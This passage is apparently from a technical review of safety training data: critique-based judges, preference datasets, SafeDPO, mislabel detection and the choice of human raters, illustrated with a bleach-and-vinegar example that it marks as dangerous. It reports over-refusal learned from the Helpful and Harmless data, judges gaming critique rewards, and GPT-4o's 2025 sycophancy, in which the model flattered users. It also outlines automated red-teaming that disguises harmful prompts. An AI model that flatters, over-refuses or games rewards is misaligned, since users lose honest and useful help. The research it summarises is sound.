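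The method can overrate a critique, because a model can ignore it and solve the problem from scratch. Tang and colleagues adjusted the prompt and added a check to discourage this, but a strong solver could still make up for a weak critique. The standard also suits some training methods better than others. A good model might remove the vinegar after reading only "This advice is unsafe," and the critique would then earn full credit. That score is fair if the critique will guide a revision or a self-teacher, but CUT needs the critique itself to identify the unsafe word.

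Recognising that a solution is wrong and identifying the error are separate abilities in current tests too. Recchia and colleagues gave models long solutions to questions in medicine, mathematics, science, law and other fields, and asked whether each was flawed and, if so, where. On a set of very difficult science questions, GPT-4o recognised flawed solutions about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini but was much worse at identifying the flaw.

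### Human critiques as a training target

Developers increasingly train judge models to compare two responses, write a critique and then pick the better one. Such a judge is called a generative reward model, because its verdict can serve as the reward when training another model. Training usually rewards the judge only for picking the response people preferred. A random pick between two responses can be right half the time, and training then reinforces whatever critique the judge wrote.

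*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared critiques by model judges with human critiques of the same responses in HelpSteer3. Even when the verdict was correct, the critique was flawed in 26.10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for a 7-billion-parameter judge. In mathematics, by contrast, models very rarely reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning, because there are too many possible answers for guessing to work often.

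Wang and colleagues then added a reward for agreeing with the human critique. A wrong verdict earns 0 and a right one earns 1, plus a bonus if the main points of the two critiques overlap enough. They measure overlap by F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's points that the person also made) and recall (the share of the person's points that the judge also made). A judge can raise its recall by criticizing everything, so using recall alone encouraged judges to exploit the reward, which fits the experience with CriticGPT.

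The extra reward changed the judges' vocabulary. The judge trained only on verdicts used words such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful" more often, while the one trained on human critiques used "unusable", "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often. The judge trained on critiques also used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the other. Rewarding only the verdict naturally leads to generic praise, because "A is more comprehensive" can justify almost any choice of A. Such praise is no more useful for finding faults than the praise in UltraFeedback.

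The new critiques were also more useful. When Gemini 2.5 Pro revised programs using only the new critiques, 87.2% passed a coding test, compared with 82.3% using critiques from the verdict-only judge. The gains were smaller in mathematics (1.4 points) and general chat (0.5 points).

Human critiques also helped models check other critiques. On 49 examples that Wang and colleagues labelled themselves, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when asked directly whether a critique was correct, and 92% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 49% and 86%. Comparison helps because a model that can't see a fault itself can still notice when a critique disagrees with the human one.

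Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, kept more of the detail in human critiques. They trained one model to list the key points that a sound critique should cover, and another to mark each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. If $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of points with each mark, the score is

$$\frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique of the bleach answer might need to cover three points: the mixture releases chlorine, an open window doesn't make it safe, and water is the right thing to add. A critique that makes only the first point scores 2/4, or 0.5. If it also recommends ammonia instead of water, it scores 2/5, or 0.4, so misstating a point lowers the score more than omitting it. But the score counts only points on the list. A critique could cover all three, falsely add that fresh air stops bleach from working, and still score 1. This is a serious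 gap for token-level training, because the invented fault would flag correct words as errors.

When a judge was trained with a reward for critique quality, using 12,000 human critiques among 60,000 preference pairs, 17.14% of its correct verdicts came with unreliable critiques. Without that reward, the share was 25.81%. More human critiques improved the results, but even a few thousand helped. Both papers tested critique quality on HelpSteer3, whose developers had removed unsafe prompts, so the evidence concerns helpfulness. No one has yet tested whether a judge trained this way also finds dangers more reliably.

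### Critiques written to fit a safety label

Critiques of harmful responses are scarcer, and developers often have a model write them from existing labels. In *SAFETY-J*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used this method to build a 7-billion-parameter safety judge for English and Chinese. They collected 19,030 query-response pairs, mostly from existing safety datasets. Three experts checked whether each response was safe, settling disagreements (about 13% of cases) by majority vote. Llama 3 70B or Qwen-72B-Chat then received the query, response and label, and wrote a critique explaining the label.

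Giving the critic the label nearly guarantees the right verdict, but the critic then has to give a reason whether or not it can identify the problem. A model that hasn't learned about chlorine may attribute the bleach answer's unsafe label to the missing goggles. If the label itself is wrong, the critic will probably invent a fault to match. People reviewed the critiques and removed about 3%, but the stated grounds for removal were contradicting the label or having the wrong format, so a critique with the right verdict and the wrong reason would pass.

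A correct verdict can come with a bad explanation. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues collected GPT-4's explanations of whether 648 computer programs worked, choosing for each program the explanation with the correct verdict. GPT-4 had reached some of these verdicts itself. For others, the prompt had implied the answer, for instance by asking it to point out "the bug". Programmers found problems with 323 of the 648 explanations, about half. This count combines both kinds of verdict, and the model and task differ from those in *SAFETY-J*, so it can't give an error rate for safety critiques. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) face the same problem in *CompassJudger-2*. They had a newer model rewrite judgments by older models such as ChatGPT, and kept the rewrites whose verdict matched the human label.

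*SAFETY-J* also gives its verdict before its critique. Putting the critique first reduced its accuracy by 6.2 points on one test and by 0.2 to 1.7 on four others. The finished judge therefore works much as its training data was produced, by choosing a label and then justifying it. The critiques still helped, since training without them lowered accuracy by up to 3.7 points.

Liu and colleagues compared their judge model's critiques with ones written by experts. They split each critique into separate statements and had Qwen-72B-Chat assess them. In English, 90.4% of the judge model's statements were factually accurate, but its critiques included only 69.9% of the points the experts made. For GPT-4o, the figures were 86.5% and 60.4%. Omissions were much more common than false statements, and CUT reinforces unsafe content that a critique fails to mention.

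*SAFETY-J* also tested whether its critiques led to safer answers, applying the *RealCritic* standard to harm. Of 100 responses by Qwen-14B-Chat to difficult Chinese queries, 42 were safe. After Qwen revised its responses, 61 were safe using critiques from the first version of the judge, 78 using those from the final version, and 51 using those from ShieldLM, a rival safety judge. On a related Chinese test, ShieldLM's statements were about as accurate as those of the final *SAFETY-J* judge, but covered only about 61% of the experts' points, compared with 76%. This suggests that the final judge's critiques helped more because they identified more of the real faults, although the judges differed in other ways too. The experiment also didn't test revision without critiques, which worked just as well for large models in Constitutional AI.

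A developer could screen safety critiques more strictly by changing only the words each critique identifies as unsafe, then having a judge that hasn't seen the critique assess the edited answer. For example, a model might recommend cleaning with bleach and vinegar and tell the user to open a window. A critique that the mixture releases chlorine gas passes, because replacing "vinegar" with "water" makes the answer safe. A critique that objects to "open a window" fails, because deleting those words leaves the answer just as dangerous. "This advice is unsafe" also fails, because it doesn't specify which words to change.

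## What existing preference datasets count as better

The chosen response in a preference pair is better only by the standard the raters applied. They may have picked the more helpful response, the safer one, the one they liked more, or the less bad of two poor ones. These standards usually lead to the same choice when one response is good and the other dangerous, but often lead to different choices when both are unsafe.

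### One unsafe pair, several standards

Suppose a model gives two answers to a user who wants a stronger cleaner. The first is "mix bleach with vinegar and open a window". The second is "Great idea! Mix bleach with vinegar, scrub for ten minutes and rinse twice." Both answers recommend a mixture that releases chlorine gas.

| Standard | Chosen answer | What DPO can learn from the pair |
|---|---|---|
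| More helpful | Second | To give fuller instructions |
| Safer | First | To mention ventilation |
| More pleasing | Second | To praise the user's plan |
| Less bad overall | Either, depending on the rater | Any of these |

Both answers in this pair contain vinegar, so no preference label on it can teach the model to leave the vinegar out. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. A dataset can measure preferences only about features that differ between the responses. Developers often run likelihood training on the chosen responses before DPO, which makes "vinegar" more likely whichever answer the rater picked.

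### The Helpful and Harmless dataset

Anthropic's 2022 Helpful and Harmless dataset uses two standards for which response is better. For the helpful portion, about 73% of the data, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and picked the more helpful of two responses. For the harmless portion, they tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful of the two, ignoring all other qualities, and the dataset labels the other response as chosen. Anthropic left harm undefined to encourage variety, and the prompts range from violent crime to what the model would write in alphabet soup. The data has no severity labels, so every pair counts equally.

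Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the dataset. They read a random tenth of the 42,000 chosen responses in the harmless portion and sorted them into three groups:

| Chosen response | Share (%) | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8 | A refusal on safety grounds, or an explanation of the harm |
| Unhelpful | 44.5 | Nonsense, a misunderstanding, a repeated question or a request for more information |
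| Harmful | 43.7 | An answer to the harmful request, or a harmful opinion about a minority group |

Only one person read each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain, but even a large error would leave acceptable responses in the minority. In most of these pairs, "harmless" meant that the model had failed to answer or that the alternative was worse.

To see what models learn from this, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, old models without extensive safety training: GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They first trained each model to maximize the likelihood of the chosen responses, then applied DPO, using one of three versions of the data. The first version contained only the helpful portion, and the second was the full dataset. The third left out every pair whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They then tested the models on XSTest,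 which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that sound unsafe.

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused (%): helpful only, full, filtered | Safe prompts refused (%): helpful only, full, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1, 61.2, 49.2 | 0.1, 33.7, 23.2 |
| Pythia | 1.4, 44.2, 39.3 | 0.1, 16.0, 17.2 |
| OPT | 1.0, 62.5, 59.3 | 0.1, 26.0, 21.4 |

The full dataset taught the models to refuse, but it also caused a lot of over-refusal. The safety gain is probably smaller than it looks, because a program counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the models had also become more likely to write sentences like "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking". The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful portion. Since 44.5% of the chosen responses in the audit were failures to answer,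 some of the apparent refusals may be the same kind of failure.

Over-refusal also varied by identity group. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless portion of the data, and "old" and "young" more often in the helpful portion. When the researchers put different identity terms into the same safe prompts, GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of those with "African American" and 88% of those with "Hispanic", but 30% with "young" and 20% with "older". Filtering reduced these refusals for almost every term, but it also lowered refusals of unsafe prompts by 3 to 12 points. Chehbouni and colleagues filtered the data to test the cause of over-refusal, not to produce a better dataset.

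### Intended and unintended lessons

A model can still learn something about safety from a dataset full of harmful chosen responses, as long as the rejected ones are usually worse. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured this by comparing two small reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. One was trained on three general datasets, and the other on those three plus the Helpful and Harmless data.

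GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts in all 160,800 pairs for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the target features, the ones the data should teach. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and a positive tone, which a reward model may learn by accident. The researchers then fitted the reward $r$ for each text with a regression:

$$r(t_i) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t_i(\tau) + \varepsilon_i$$

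Here $t_i(\tau)$ is 1 if the text has feature $\tau$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\alpha_i$ accounts for the prompt, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$, called the feature imprint, estimates how many points of reward the feature adds when the other features stay the same.

The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the model that hadn't trained on the dataset and 2.09 in the one that had. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. All else equal, the first model would score an eloquent, harmful answer 2.25 points above a plain, harmless one, and the second would score it 1.28 points below. So the labels favour harmlessness on average, despite what the audit found in individual chosen responses, but the second model still rewarded eloquence, which nobody intended.

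The reward model did much worse on individual pairs. After training, it still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of them, which Revel and colleagues call alignment resistance. In 8% of all pairs, the earlier model's ranking matched the human label and the later model's didn't.

Some of these disagreements may be the raters' mistakes. Where GPT-4 Turbo's feature labels favoured one response, they matched the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked correctly, but in 34% of the pairs that both ranked incorrectly. The models could also share a bias that the raters didn't have. GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured neither response in 73% of pairs, so there was little to learn about either target feature from many of them.

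Tone alone had a small effect. The researchers had another model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning, and the reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in positivity had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new disagreement rose by 13% when the chosen text became less positive and by 12% when the rejected text became more positive. The reward model might therefore be slightly less likely to prefer a blunt warning about chlorine gas over a cheerful recipe.

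### Separate labels for helpfulness and safety

A single preference label doesn't show which standard the annotator used. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong et al., 2024) asked annotators separately which response in each pair was more helpful and which was less harmful. It also collected a single overall preference so that researchers could compare the two approaches.

The need for separate helpfulness and harm labels is clearest in the instructions for judging helpfulness, which set harm aside. One example compares two sets of directions for stealing corporate secrets and rates the more concise set higher. Training on helpfulness labels alone would teach a model to give better criminal advice. In another example, both responses explain how to break into a government database. Annotators marked the first as more helpful and the second as less harmful, so a single label could record only one of those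 judgments.

Each of the 265,000 question-and-answer pairs in the dataset also has a label of safe or unsafe. The unsafe ones have at least one of 19 harm categories and one of three severity levels:

- Minor harm is slight or short-lived, and people can deal with it themselves.
- Moderate harm may seriously injure or kill individuals and needs professional or government help.
- Severe harm affects large groups and needs a national or international response.

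The bleach answer could kill someone, but it would count as moderate harm at most because the scale gives great weight to how many people are affected. A developer could still use the scale to weight dangerous advice more heavily than rude remarks, which the penalty in CUT cannot do. Minor harm is the hardest level to recognise. A classifier that Ji and colleagues trained on the severity labels was right 85% of the time overall but found only 47% of the answers with minor harm.

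Separate questions also seem easier to answer consistently. *Safe RLHF* (2023), an earlier project that used the same approach, reports that annotators agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% when they gave one overall preference.

With two sets of labels, developers can train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, and then adjust the balance between them during training. The cost model learns from comparisons, but it also uses the safe and unsafe labels through two extra terms in its loss:

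$$-\log \sigma\big(s_w\, C(y_w, x)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(y_l, x)\big)$$

$C$ is the cost of a response, and $s$ is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. In this loss, $y_w$ is the *more* harmful response. The terms with $s$ push the cost of harmful responses above zero and the cost of harmless ones below it.

A model trained only on comparisons could assign the two bleach answers costs of −1 and −3. The order would be right, but both costs would be below zero, which marks the answers as safe. The extra terms would then add about 4.36 to the loss. Costs of 3 and 1 give the same order and the same gap, but the extra terms add only 0.36. The safe and unsafe labels therefore let the cost model learn that the better of two answers is still unacceptable.

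Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Alpaca models with each kind of label and compared them with the original models. The table gives the share of comparisons that the fine-tuned model won.

| Model | One overall label: helpfulness, harmlessness (%) | Separate labels: helpfulness, harmlessness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4, 86.1 | 87.3, 86.5 |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3, 88.6 | 87.4, 94.0 |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5, 86.8 | 87.8, 92.5 |

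Separate labels did better in every comparison, though the gain in harmlessness for Alpaca 1 was negligible. However, the overall labels were used with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the separate labels with a version that explicitly limits cost, so the difference in training method may explain some of the improvement.

### How often both responses are unsafe

Separate labels don't help if developers use only the safety comparison and treat the preferred response as safe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF in which the chosen response was the safer one. GPT-4o-mini classified 82.2% of the chosen responses as unsafe. If the rejected responses were at least as harmful, roughly four pairs in five contained two unsafe responses. The 82.2% figure depends on the judge and its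 safety policy, and the paper doesn't compare it with the dataset's own labels.

They also found that 87.2% of the rejected responses in the single-turn conversations of the Helpful and Harmless dataset were safe. This is much less surprising, because most of the full dataset compares answers to ordinary requests for help, where a safe recipe might be rejected because the other one is better. These safe rejections become a problem when a developer treats every rejected response as an example of harm.

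Kumar and colleagues combined the two datasets, keeping only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. They used this cleaned data in all their experiments, so they didn't measure how much the cleaning improved safety. The best reason to expect a benefit comes from Razin and colleagues. Their full dataset consisted mostly of pairs of two refusals, and DPO on it made models refuse fewer unsafe requests. DPO on a filtered set, which mostly paired a refusal with a non-refusal, made them refuse more.

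SafeDPO, the DPO variant that uses safety labels, applies a similar rule automatically. *BSO* (2026) and Cherednichenko and Klypa describe how it treats pairs in which the preferred response is unsafe:

| Preferred response | Other response | Ordinary DPO | SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Keeps the order | Keeps the order |
| Safe | Unsafe | Keeps the order | Keeps the order and adds a safety margin |
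| Unsafe | Safe | Trains towards the unsafe response | Swaps the labels and adds a safety margin |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Trains towards the preferred response | Discards the pair |

Discarding pairs can be costly. If the dataset's own labels matched GPT-4o-mini's judgments, SafeDPO would throw away about four fifths of these PKU-SafeRLHF pairs.

Another method, CDPO, keeps such pairs and ranks their responses by $r - \lambda c$, where $r$ is a helpfulness score, $c$ is a harm score and $\lambda$ sets how much harm counts. Suppose the detailed bleach recipe has $r = 3$ and $c = 2.5$, and the one that mentions a window has $r = 1$ and $c = 1$. With $\lambda = 1$, the totals are 0.5 and 0, so the detailed recipe becomes the chosen response. With $\lambda = 2$, they are −2 and −1, so the one that mentions a window is chosen instead. Both recipes are dangerous, so the chosen response is unsafe whatever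 the value of $\lambda$.

### Training on both labels

Using both safety and helpfulness labels matters even when every chosen response is safe. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, trained a Llama 3 model with DPO for safety alone, for helpfulness alone, and for both. For the combined runs, the model wrote 16, 32 or 64 responses to each prompt. The chosen response was the safe one with the highest reward score, and the rejected response was the unsafe one with the lowest score, or the lowest-scoring safe one if every response was safe.

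| Training | Harmless responses (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| Safety only | 90.4 | 35.9 |
| Helpfulness only | 30.0 | 68.3 |
| Both at once, 16 responses per prompt | 99.5 | 54.4 |
| Both at once, 64 responses per prompt | 99.4 | 54.3 |

Training on one standard made the model worse on the other. Training on both at once improved both, though helpfulness remained well below what helpfulness training alone had achieved. Training for the two goals in sequence instead, with 16 responses per prompt, left the model just as harmless but lowered its helpfulness win rate to 39.6%.

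Generating more responses per prompt didn't raise the limit on helpfulness, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the prompts. On prompts that tested only safety, more than 30% of the model's responses received the lowest helpfulness score. Few answers to a request for a burglary plan can be both safe and useful, so pairs built from that request mostly train the model to refuse. The bleach question allows many such answers, since good cleaning advice is both safe and useful.

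The MORA method therefore rewrites the prompts. It finds prompts that the model answers safely but unhelpfully, then uses a language model to merge each one with a request that calls for a different quality. A burglary request might become a homeowner's question about how burglars get in and which locks stop them. MORA keeps a new prompt only if it draws both safe and unsafe responses from the model, which can form an informative pair. In training for both goals at once, MORA raised the average reward by 4.6%.

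When none of the candidates is clearly unsafe, NEST, Zhang and colleagues' method for choosing natural safe responses, takes the rejected response from those that a model has marked as unhelpful. This pair can discourage needless refusals, which a comparison of harm alone can't do.

### User approval

On LMArena, a public site where users compare responses from different models and vote for the one they like, preferences can conflict directly with safety. Movva and colleagues analysed these votes by converting the difference between two responses into a small set of features, having a language model describe each feature, and estimating its effect on the vote with length held constant. They estimated that refusing lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a toxic request, and the other often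 complied and won.

The Helpful and Harmless raters had the opposite preference. Engaging with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's chance of being preferred by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets would therefore train on contradictory labels.

Movva and colleagues tested a simple repair by swapping the chosen and rejected labels on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs with the strongest refusal feature and training a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the modified data. This raised accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, where random guessing would score 25%, with no significant loss on other tests. A reward model that scores far below chance has learned to score unsafe responses higher than safe ones, and relabelling a fairly small number of pairs reversed this. The new reward model was still wrong more than half the time, and the experiment didn't include training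 a language model with it, so the effect on over-refusal is unknown.

Users may also approve of a response because it agrees with them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

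OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and its early assessment was that these changes and the user ratings may have caused the problem in combination. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable responses. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

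User approval also made the problem harder to catch. Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. If a developer trains a model on approval and then tests it on approval, a model that has learned to please people will pass.

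A thumbs-up on the bleach answer would be even less informative than a written positive judgment. The user may click it before mixing anything and, like most people in the household cleaning survey, may not know the rule against the mixture. A thumbs-down is more useful because it usually means something went wrong, but it doesn't show what.

### Finding mislabelled pairs

Changing the standard won't correct a rater who misapplied it. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, look for such mistakes by estimating how each training pair affects a reward model's performance on a small set of trusted pairs. For a training pair $d_i$, the influence is

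$$I(d_i) = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d_i)$$

$L_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on the trusted pairs and $\ell(d_i)$ is the loss on the training pair. The gradients ($\nabla$) show how each loss changes with the model's parameters. $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the parameters would move if the pair had slightly more weight. A positive influence means extra weight on the pair would make the model worse on the trusted set.

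Suppose the reward model has only one parameter and $H$ is 1. The gradient of the trusted loss is −2, so the trusted loss falls as the parameter rises. The gradient of the loss on one training pair is 0.5, so training on that pair lowers the parameter. The pair's influence is −(−2) × 0.5 = 1, which is positive, so the pair is suspect.

To test the method, Min and colleagues flipped some labels in the helpful portion of Anthropic's dataset to favour long responses in one experiment and sycophantic responses in another. A flipped pair received a higher influence score than an unaltered pair about 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, compared with about 60% for other scoring methods. Sycophancy is harder to detect because it depends on what the user believes.

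The method also found genuine labelling mistakes in the original data. The researchers scored the pairs using a trusted set that favoured concise answers, then had people check the labels of the 100 highest-scoring pairs.

| Pairs checked | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the highest influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 chosen at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

These scores are useful for choosing which pairs people should check, but they aren't reliable enough to change labels automatically, because flipping all 100 suspect pairs would correct 47 labels and make 38 correct ones wrong. Relabelling the LMArena votes was safer because it targeted one recognisable pattern, voters rejecting a justified refusal.

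As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough to detect the flipped labels, so a developer could pay experts to prepare them. But the pairs need to resemble the training data. When they came from a different dataset, the detection rate for length fell from 80% to 62%. Min and colleagues didn't test the method on harm. Using it for safety would require trusted pairs in which an expert had recognised dangers that ordinary raters miss, such as the chlorine gas.

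Both bleach answers are dangerous, so swapping their labels would still leave a dangerous answer as the chosen one. Even a perfect detector of mislabelled pairs couldn't fix this. The developer would have to discard the pair or add a safe response.

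## Choosing and collecting data for a given model

The responses in a public dataset show the faults of the models that wrote them, and a developer's own model may have different faults. To correct those, the developer has to find prompts that the model answers unsafely, sample its responses, have them judged, check the judgments, build a training set, train the model, and repeat the process with the corrected model. Researchers have tested a complete loop of this kind on safety using preference pairs, but only on general tasks using critiques. The evidence for the individual steps is similarly mixed.

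| Step | Choice to make | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|
| Gather prompts | A fixed list, or prompts written to expose this model's faults | Safety |
| Sample responses | Whose responses, and how many per prompt | Safety |
| Get judgments | Who judges, and what they look for | Agreement between judges, on safety and on general quality |
| Check judgments | Which ones need a second look | Mostly general faults |
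| Build the training set | Which pairs or critiques to keep | Safety for pairs, general faults for critiques |
| Train | Which method, and how to test the result | Safety for pairs and self-teachers, general faults for CUT |
| Repeat | When to stop, and whether to update the critic | Safety for pairs, general faults for critiques |

### Finding prompts that draw unsafe answers

A developer must first decide what counts as unsafe. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company did this for conversations about mental health. Its staff wrote detailed guides to ideal and undesired responses, and outside experts reviewed the definitions before the company retrained the model.

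Ordinary use supplies very few examples of unsafe outputs. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A random sample of 10,000 messages would include about five, and the model might answer all five well. OpenAI therefore also tests its models on conversations chosen because they are likely to go wrong.

Reported incidents are another source of prompts. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, reviewed more than 700 of them and collected 68 conversations in which a deployed AI system had misbehaved. They also corrected each conversation, changing only the system's replies. The most common problem was false or invented information, in more than a third of the incidents. The collection is too small to train on and contains only failures that someone publicised, but it can suggest prompts that a list of obviously harmful requests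 would leave out.

Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, automated the search for prompts that elicit unsafe answers from four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. (Weak supervision here means labels from automatic classifiers instead of people.) They began with 12,400 unsafe prompts. In each of 15 rounds, one language model expanded up to 1,000 prompts into new requests, and another disguised the intent of those requests. The target model answered each disguised request several times, and classifiers scored every answer for safety and helpfulness. A request succeeded if at least one answer was both unsafe and helpful, which excluded answers too garbled to be useful. The researchers periodically retrained the two prompt-writing models on the successful requests, so the search kept up with the target model's current weaknesses.

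The comparison model was trained by the same method on about 70,000 human-labelled pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF's developers. With as little as an eleventh of the data, the automated loop scored 17.1% better for safety on a set of attack prompts, but 6.75% worse for helpfulness. On a larger safety benchmark, it scored 12.3% better for safety and 7.5% better for helpfulness. When people rated the answers, the safety advantage shrank to 7.94%, which suggests that the automatic scores somewhat overstate the method's performance.

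The two training sets differed in their responses and labels as well as their prompts, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the search for prompts. Saha and colleagues also first removed each model's existing safety training, and they warn that results may differ for a model that still has it. Such a model would give fewer unsafe answers to learn from.

This search would probably miss the bleach question, because it starts from harmful requests and disguises them, and someone who wants a stronger household cleaner has no harmful intent. A developer needs a separate set of everyday questions to which a plausible answer could be dangerous, on subjects such as cleaning, medicines, electrical repairs and food storage. The developer also needs harmless requests that sound dangerous, to detect over-refusal.

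### Sampling the model's responses

The model's own responses are the natural choice for building both preference pairs and critiques. In the comparison of seven kinds of preference pair, pairs built from the model's own responses gave the lowest attack success rates. For critiques, the reason is that a critique of another model's mistake may concern words that this model would never have written.

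The number of responses per prompt matters more when the fault is rare. If the model recommends vinegar in a fraction $p$ of its responses, the chance that at least one of $n$ responses does so is $1-(1-p)^n$.

| Share of dangerous answers | 4 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% |

If a model responds unsafely to a prompt 10% of the time, a developer who samples only four responses will usually conclude that the model is safe on that prompt. Judging 64 responses to every prompt is expensive, so a sensible compromise is to sample a few responses to each prompt, then many more to prompts similar to those that produced unsafe responses.

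### Choosing human judges

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to produce training data for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT from 2022. The company wanted people who could spot harmful outputs, so it screened candidates in four ways:

- They flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and OpenAI compared their flags with its researchers' own.
- They ranked several responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI compared the rankings with its researchers'.
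- They wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement on the first two tests and a score of 6 on the third, but made the final selection by judgment. The screening suits toxic, sexual or violent text. It wouldn't test whether someone recognises hidden dangers, because advice like "mix bleach with vinegar and open a window" is dangerous but unlikely to provoke strong feelings. To test for that skill, a developer could show candidates ordinary-looking answers, some containing a known hazard, and hire those who find the hazards.

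Good labelers also need the right instructions. While collecting InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told its labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user. It put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. A labeler who passed every test could therefore have chosen the more useful of two dangerous answers. Separate safety labels would have recorded that both were dangerous. OpenAI also stopped asking whether an output was "potentially harmful", because labelers had to guess too much about how people would use it. It instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the output gave harmful advice.

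More recent work on mental health relies on specialists. OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, more than 170 of whom wrote ideal responses, analysed the model's answers, rated their safety or advised on the approach. Anthropic uses workers from data-work platforms to choose between responses, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour, according to the Claude Opus 4.8 system card as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that records provisions from technology companies' documents. The quoted passage covers pay and working conditions but not how workers qualify to judge harm.

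### When experts disagree

Even experts can disagree about which responses are desirable. OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time, but much of that agreement could be due to chance if most responses were acceptable. Two judges who each approved 80% of responses at random would agree 68% of the time.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found much weaker agreement on finer scales. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, three psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about mental health. They used eight five-point scales for qualities such as the severity of possible harm, clinical correctness and empathy. The study measured agreement by intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all the variation in ratings comes from real differences between responses and near 0 when almost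 none does. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the scales, below the usual minimum of 0.40 for acceptable agreement.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm and least about those on ADHD. In interviews, each explained a consistent approach. One put safety first, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that none of the experts holds, and they recommend methods that preserve the disagreement. Three people are too few to show how common these views are, but the study shows that certified experts with shared instructions may still produce contradictory training labels.

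How a developer should handle disagreement between judges depends on its cause. If two judges disagree about whether vinegar and bleach are dangerous together, one of them is wrong, and a chemist can settle it. If they disagree about how firmly a model should direct a suicidal user to a hotline, adding more judges won't produce a correct answer. The developer has to choose a policy, write it down and ask the judges to apply it. Developers can tell these cases apart if they keep each judge's rating and reasons instead of only the average.

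### Asking a model for critiques

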